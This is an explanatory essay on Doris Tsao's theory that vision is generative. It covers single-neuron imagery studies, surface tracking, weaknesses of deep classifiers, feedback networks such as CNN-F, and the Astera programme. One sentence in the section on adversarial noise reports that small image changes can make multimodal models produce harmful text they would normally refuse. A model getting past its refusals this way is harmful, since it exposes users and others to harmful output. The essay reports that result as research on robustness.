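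The team recorded 714 neurons in 16 patients, in a part of the temporal lobe that represents objects. Of these, 456 responded selectively to one of five categories, such as faces or plants, and 367 of those had a preferred axis like those of face cells in macaques. Six patients then imagined objects they had seen earlier. In that part of the experiment, 43 of the 107 neurons with a preferred axis (about 40%) became active again. Their responses followed the same axes as during viewing, so a neuron that fired more for one object than another when the patient saw them tended to do the same when the patient imagined them.

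The team could use this activity to reconstruct what a patient was imagining. Wrong reconstructions were often close, such as a pot instead of a teacup, according to the Simons Foundation's *Seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026). Fleming and Dijkstra add in a commentary, *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (2026), that a visual code explained the activity better than a code based on meaning. They think 40% is probably a lower bound on the overlap, partly because the recordings are noisy.

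This is the best evidence so far that the human brain can recreate the visual code for an object when the person isn't seeing it. Wadia and colleagues call it single-neuron evidence for a generative model. Tsao told the Simons Foundation that AI systems that make images from prompts use "the same computational process" they found in the brain. The recordings don't establish that much, because they show the resulting activity, not the process that produces it. The patients imagined objects they had already seen, so their brains could have replayed stored patterns instead of building images from a model of how objects look. Fleming and Dijkstra list the source of this top-down control as an open question, and Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) reports that the team plans to look for the signal that triggers the reactivation.

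Findings about imagining also may not apply to seeing. Thomas Naselaris, another speaker at the 2023 symposium, considers it obvious that the human visual system can generate images but asks what this ability is for. Imagery might depend on the same generative model that people use to see. Or systems for memory or planning might use visual cortex, and their signals might contribute nothing to sight or even interfere with it. The imagery study fits both possibilities.

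People with aphantasia, who report no mental images, raise a problem for Tsao's further claim that the output of feedback is what a person experiences. Fleming and Dijkstra note that such people can still activate similar brain areas. If their neurons recreate the same visual code without any experience, generating the code is not enough for consciousness. But one recent study suggests that their neurons may use a subtly different code, in which case Tsao's claim could still be true.

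### Does conscious vision come in frames?

Tsao also told Carroll about recordings that her group had not yet published. She thinks the brain collects measurements for a while, then combines them into what the person sees, so that conscious vision consists of separate moments. In her view, the person is unconscious between these moments without noticing. In the case her group studied, she said, there were periods of up to a few hundred milliseconds when the neurons did not represent what the animal was consciously seeing.

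She also cited the wagon-wheel illusion. If a wheel with spokes 30 degrees apart turns 25 degrees between two frames of a film, each spoke lands 5 degrees short of where the next one was, and the wheel seems to turn slowly backwards. People can see the same effect on a real wheel. The neuroscientist Dale Purves inferred from this that the brain, too, takes samples. But the illusion might instead occur because neurons that detect motion respond to the wrong direction. Tsao herself explains reverse phi, a different illusion of false movement, by the properties of such neurons.

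The argument would therefore depend mostly on the recordings, and especially on how the group determined what a monkey was conscious of at each moment. Even evidence that perception comes in frames would not settle whether it is generated, since a feedforward system could also deliver its results at intervals.

### Moving eyes and stable surfaces

Vision must also account for the viewer's own movements, which are the basis of Tsao and her father's theory of surfaces. Each quick jump of the eyes, called a saccade, shifts the whole image on the retina, yet the world seems to stay still. By comparing the shift it predicted with the actual one, the brain could tell whether an object really moved.

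Divya Subramanian and colleagues tested whether two macaques combined such predictions with prior expectations, as Bayesian inference requires. Subramanian reported at the symposium that the monkeys relied more on prior expectations when uncertainty came from their own movements. When it came from noise in the image, they relied on them less, contrary to Bayes' rule, and probably used a discriminative strategy. The activity of neurons in the frontal eye field, an area that helps control eye movements, predicted the discriminative behaviour but not the Bayesian behaviour. The same animal can evidently use both strategies, and the frontal eye field supports the discriminative one, which Tsao's theory does not emphasise.

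Border-ownership neurons remain the clearest sign that the brain represents surfaces, though their early responses do not show whether it generates them. Tsao also works on tree shrews, which have good eyesight and are close relatives of primates. She told Carroll that their V2 seems to do much of what inferotemporal cortex does in primates, and even contains face cells. This could weaken the face-vase argument, which depends on different areas representing the edges and the object. If V2 in tree shrews also assigns edges to objects, which Tsao did not claim, local connections might be enough to make the two representations agree.

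Tsao thinks "we don't understand" how the brain turns all these features into separate, lasting objects. Her lab is looking for the answer in the dorsal stream, work she describes as independent of her research on faces.

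## What does Tsao say deep networks lack, and what should be built instead?

Tsao thinks artificial vision has skipped the step from visual features to lasting objects, which she thinks neuroscience has yet to explain. A deep network is a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. Training sets the strengths, or weights, of the connections. In 2021 Tsao and Tsao wrote that deep networks that classify images rely heavily on texture, are highly sensitive to the distribution of their training images, and can be fooled by small amounts of well-placed noise that people cannot see.

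These criticisms rested on other researchers' experiments. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. When shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the networks tended to answer "elephant". Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had explained in 2014 how noise too faint to see can change a network's answer. A unit might compute a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with weights of average size 0.01. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. This may change the label even though no single pixel changes noticeably.

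### One bear, several answers

Tsao and Tsao tested four classification networks on images from the artificial video they had used to test their surface-finding program. They took one frame with a partly hidden bear and made an image for each of four stages of processing: the original frame, the map of regions enclosed by edges, the bear's tracked surface with its internal texture patch, and the same surface without the patch. A person can see a bear in all four images, but the networks gave three or four different answers, and they were reliably right only on the last image.

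The demonstration shows that isolating an object helped these classifiers, but it is weaker evidence that they failed because they had no representation of surfaces. The images were cluttered and also unlike ordinary photographs, because the objects and background had random-noise textures and a region map is a patchwork of flat colours. A classifier trained on more unusual images might have recognised the bear without a separate surface stage.

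The tracker that lost the objects in the same video was a space-time memory network, which stores earlier frames and compares new ones with them. Tsao and Tsao object that most trackers expect an object to look similar from one frame to the next, with "similar" defined in various ad hoc ways, instead of checking whether the two views show overlapping parts of the same surface.

### A layer for surfaces

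Tsao and Tsao recommend that artificial vision systems represent surfaces explicitly, at a stage between pixels and object labels. This stage would record which parts of the image belong to each surface, along with the surface's shape and position. Matching different views finds an object's boundary and also determines its distance and curvature. One mechanism could therefore serve segmentation, tracking and three-dimensional reconstruction, which computer-vision researchers have largely pursued separately.

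The surface layer could also supply training data for recognition. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar descriptions to two views of the same scene and different descriptions to views of different scenes. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had pointed out a problem with scenes that contain several objects. If one frame shows a dog beside a ball and the next shows the dog beside a tree, matching whole frames pushes the network to treat the ball and the tree as alike. A tracker would match the dog in one frame to the dog in the next, providing many views of each object it followed without human labels. But the network would also learn the tracker's mistakes, such as treating a cup and a table as one object if the tracker had merged them.

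Tsao and Tsao also suggest using event-based cameras, which detect changes in light as a retina does and can work at an effective 50,000 frames per second, compared with about 30 for ordinary video. An object that crosses 600 pixels in a second moves 20 pixels between ordinary frames. That is the largest shift their program uses as a starting point for its search. With the faster camera, the object would move only 0.012 pixels between readings, so the program would have far fewer candidate matches to check.

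### A classifier with generative feedback

Tsao has also helped build networks with the kind of feedback she thinks the brain uses. In *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020), Huang, Gornet and five colleagues, including Tsao, added this feedback to a convolutional network, a common type of classifier that applies the same small filters across an image. They called the result CNN-F.

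CNN-F first classifies an image in the ordinary way. Its early layers turn the image into features, *h*, and its later layers turn these into a score for each label. The network also records which units were active and where in each small neighbourhood the response was strongest. These records keep detail that the label loses, such as where the boot is in an image labelled "boot".

The network then runs its later layers backwards, with the same weights, to generate the features *g* that the scores and records predict. It moves its current features part of the way towards the prediction:

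*h*(new) = *h* + η(*g* − *h*),

where η is the size of the step. If a feature has the value 1.0, the prediction is 0.6 and η is 0.25, the new value is 0.9. CNN-F classifies the adjusted features and repeats the cycle.

Feedback also changes what the forward pass transmits. A standard unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit in CNN-F does the same where the prediction is positive or zero, but where the prediction is negative, it replaces positive values with zero and passes on the size of negative ones. The network is meant to settle into a state in which the label, the features and the records are each the most probable given the other two. Huang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a network of CNN-F units has the form that Bayes' rule gives for finding the label in their generative model.

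They trained CNN-F on clean images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and then attacked it with adversarial noise. It withstood the attacks better than the same network without feedback, especially when the noise was stronger, and its answers improved over successive rounds. Feedback also moved blurred and noisy pictures towards their clean versions.

The researchers then combined feedback with adversarial training, in which a network is trained on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Each network was scored on the attack that lowered its accuracy most. The ordinary network classified 42.3% of the images correctly, and CNN-F classified 48.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary network reached 77.1%, and CNN-F reached 79.6% when its scores were averaged over its rounds. Accuracy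 on clean images hardly changed.

CNN-F's advantage over the ordinary network depended on the attack. SPSA, which searches for damaging noise by trial and error, cut CNN-F's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 51.5% when it targeted the final answer, but left the ordinary network at 66.6%. CNN-F also had extra training objectives, including one that pulled the features it generated for an attacked image towards those of the clean original. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better training rather than from feedback during recognition. Imbue (2021), introducing an interview with Huang, reports that the design also performs about as well with fewer labels.

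### Filling in a hidden face

Tsao and three colleagues later applied generative feedback to partly covered faces in *A Feedback Mechanism in Generative Networks to Remove Visual Degradation* (Tolooshams, Shi and colleagues, 2025). They used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can therefore turn pure noise into a new image in many small steps. Without guidance, a diffusion model trained on faces could produce any plausible face, so they added feedback that corrects the network's representation until it better explains the image the network receives.

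Bayes' rule provides the usual basis for such a correction. Let *x* be the complete face and *o* the partly covered image, and let ∇ₓ stand for the direction of change in *x* that most increases a quantity. Then

∇ₓ log p(*x* | *o*) = ∇ₓ log p(*x*) + ∇ₓ log p(*o* | *x*).

The first term on the right makes the face more plausible, and the second makes it match the image better. Where a scarf covers the chin, the second term is zero, so the model has to rely on what it has learned about how the parts of a face are related. For example, suppose forehead and chin brightness vary by the same amount across pictures and have a correlation of 0.8. If the visible forehead is 10 units brighter than average, the best linear guess is that the chin is 8 units brighter than average.

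Tolooshams and colleagues report that information about the face appeared later in the network's feedback when the image was degraded, which resembles the delay in monkeys' face cells. The resemblance is only suggestive, because recordings of responses to degraded faces by Shi, who co-authored the model, fit a feedforward account. The abstract gives no figures for how accurately the model restored the faces, which matters because a convincing restoration can still be wrong. *When Diffusion Models Forget Who You Are* (2026) is about diffusion models losing a person's identity when they fill in large hidden areas of a face.

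### How far do the criticisms still apply?

The classifiers that Tsao and Tsao criticised date from around 2020. Some of their weaknesses have since shrunk in networks that have no surface layer, and some evidence that this was possible already existed. Geirhos and colleagues had retrained their network, without changing its architecture, on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the label. When shape and texture conflicted, the retrained network followed shape in 81% of its decisions, up from 22%, compared with about 96% for people. Most of the texture bias therefore came from the training images rather than a missing stage of processing.

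Generative models have gone further. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Geirhos turned the image generator Imagen into a classifier. They added noise to a picture, had Imagen remove it under each candidate label, and chose the label that gave the best restoration. This is analysis by synthesis with a fixed list of hypotheses. The classifier followed shape 99% of the time, which is good evidence for Tsao's view that generating images makes recognition more like a person's. But Imagen had also learned from far more pictures than ImageNet contains, so generation may not be the only reason for the result.

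Adversarial noise has been harder to overcome. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, with the same limit of 8 steps that Huang and colleagues had used. They estimated that people would score about 90%. They used a much larger feedforward network and trained it partly on synthetic images from a diffusion model. The generative model helped during training, but recognition needed no feedback. Multimodal models, which take in images and text, are also vulnerable. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that small changes to an image could make such models write harmful text that they would normally refuse to produce.

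Learned trackers can now find an object again after it has disappeared completely, which the geometric theory alone cannot do. SAM 2, which Meta released in 2024 in its Segment Anything series, follows an object that a user has marked in a video. It can find the object again because it keeps a memory of earlier frames and estimates in each new frame whether the object is visible. Its developers reported that it could still lose objects after long occlusions or confuse them in crowded scenes. SAM 3, released in 2025, can find and follow every object that matches a short phrase. These models produce the outlines of objects explicitly, as Tsao and Tsao recommended, but they learned to do so from large collections of annotated images and video. Good results on real footage also do not show that they would succeed on the artificial bear and leaves.

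Other researchers agree that a system needs to separate objects before it can reason about them. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), a set of tests for video models, lists edge detection and figure-ground separation among the operations that any visual reasoning system "must perform before higher-level inference can proceed". A video generator might learn these operations without a dedicated layer for them, because it can't draw a believable horse walking behind a fence unless it keeps the visible parts of the horse together.

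Some deep networks do have a generative model. Image and video generators have one in the statistical sense, and Tsao has compared image generators to the brain. Whether they have one in the sense of inverse graphics is less clear. A network could learn which images are probable without representing surfaces and lighting separately. It could not then change the light in a scene while keeping everything else fixed, as a graphics program can. Researchers are still working out what diffusion models represent. In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun and colleagues (2026) use one model to study how diffusion networks create endless new images from a finite training set and to derive testable predictions about recurrent circuits in the brain.

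### A generative model inside a classifier

Even a network trained only to recognise objects may contain more of a generative model than its design suggests. During training, an error signal travels backwards through the layers and adjusts the weights. In *Generative inference unifies feedback processing for learning and perception* (2025), Tahereh Toosi and Kenneth Miller of Columbia University keep the weights fixed and use the same backward path while the network processes an image. After a first pass, the backward signal changes the activity of the network's units to serve a goal, such as increasing the network's confidence in its answer. After several rounds, the altered activity shows what the network has, in effect, added to the image.

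Toosi and Miller's networks filled in illusory contours, completed shapes and produced patterns from noise, and could still recognise objects. Their examples include the face-vase drawing, whose interpretation depends on the network's prior knowledge. These results are directly relevant to Tsao's main argument because nobody had trained the networks to generate anything. The method also reproduced delayed responses in the layers of early visual cortex that receive feedback, and these responses disappeared when the researchers disrupted the feedback.

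Bayes' rule shows why a classifier's error signal can carry information about images. With *z* as the label and *o* as the image,

∇ₒ log p(*z* | *o*) = ∇ₒ log p(*o* | *z*) − ∇ₒ log p(*o*).

The left side is the change to the image that makes the classifier more confident of a label such as "cat". The right side shows that this change makes the image more typical of cats than of images in general. But the classifier supplies only the difference between the two terms on the right, so an image can score well without looking like a cat or anything else. An attacker can follow the same signal to add invisible noise that makes the network answer "cat". That may be why Toosi and Miller (2024), in *Illusions as features*, make their claim about robust networks, in which a small change to the image cannot easily change the answer. The 2025 paper also links recognition to generation only under stated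 assumptions.

The work weakens the claim that recognition networks have no generative knowledge but supports Tsao's emphasis on feedback. The networks had learned a good deal about what objects look like, but a single forward pass did not fully use that knowledge. The work also suggests why the brain has so many feedback connections, since the same ones might serve both learning and perception. No one knows whether the brain sends back error signals of this kind.

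### The programme at Astera Neuro

Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million over a decade to a programme, led by Tsao, that will pursue these ideas on a much larger scale. The programme's central hypothesis is that the brain builds its model of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as sentences are built from words. Astera's *Neuro* describes the units as symbols, meaning stable, persistent representations of the world and the self, and proposes that consciousness is the process of building and combining them. This extends the theory of surfaces well beyond vision. A tracked object would be the first kind of symbol, and thought would reuse the same machinery for abstract concepts.

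The team plans to record from large numbers of neurons while animals see and do many different things, work out the neural code, and then write activity into the brain to create or change what an animal perceives. If the code has one part for what an object is and another for where it is, a researcher could learn 20 patterns, for ten objects and ten places, and combine them into 100 scenes. For example, after recording a cup on the left and a pot on the right, the researcher could write in the patterns for "cup" and "right" together and test whether the animal behaves as if it saw a cup on the right. If the brain stored every combination separately, this should not work. Astera calls the hypothesis a bet. It also hopes to eventually write experiences into human brains, for example to restore sight.

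Tsao's group will work closely with Astera's artificial-intelligence team. Findings about the brain are meant to suggest new architectures, and the performance of those architectures is meant to test theories of the brain. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026), Astera's co-founder Jed McCaleb announced that George would lead the AI team, with more than $1 billion committed over the coming decade. George came from Google DeepMind and had earlier co-founded Vicarious, whose vision system needed relatively little training to break text-based CAPTCHAs, the distorted words websites use to keep out bots. Huang and colleagues had cited that system as another attempt to build perception from a probabilistic model. Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists learning world models efficiently among the team's problems, and the team measures progress on tasks where people still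 do much better than the best AI systems.

Astera argues that AI based on the brain's principles could be far more efficient than current systems and "naturally aligned with human cognition". To support the efficiency claim, it points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from sparse data. This shows that efficient intelligence is possible, but not that copying the brain's architecture would make a computer efficient. CNN-F, for instance, needs extra passes for every round of feedback, so it does more computation per image than the same network without feedback.

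Astera offers no experiment or detailed argument for its claim about alignment. McCaleb repeats the claim and also mentions the problem of keeping a system's goals in line with human values when circumstances change. A system that divided a scene into the same objects as a person might be easier to understand and make more familiar mistakes. But the way a system represents the world does not determine what it tries to do, and people whose brains represent objects in much the same way often want incompatible things.
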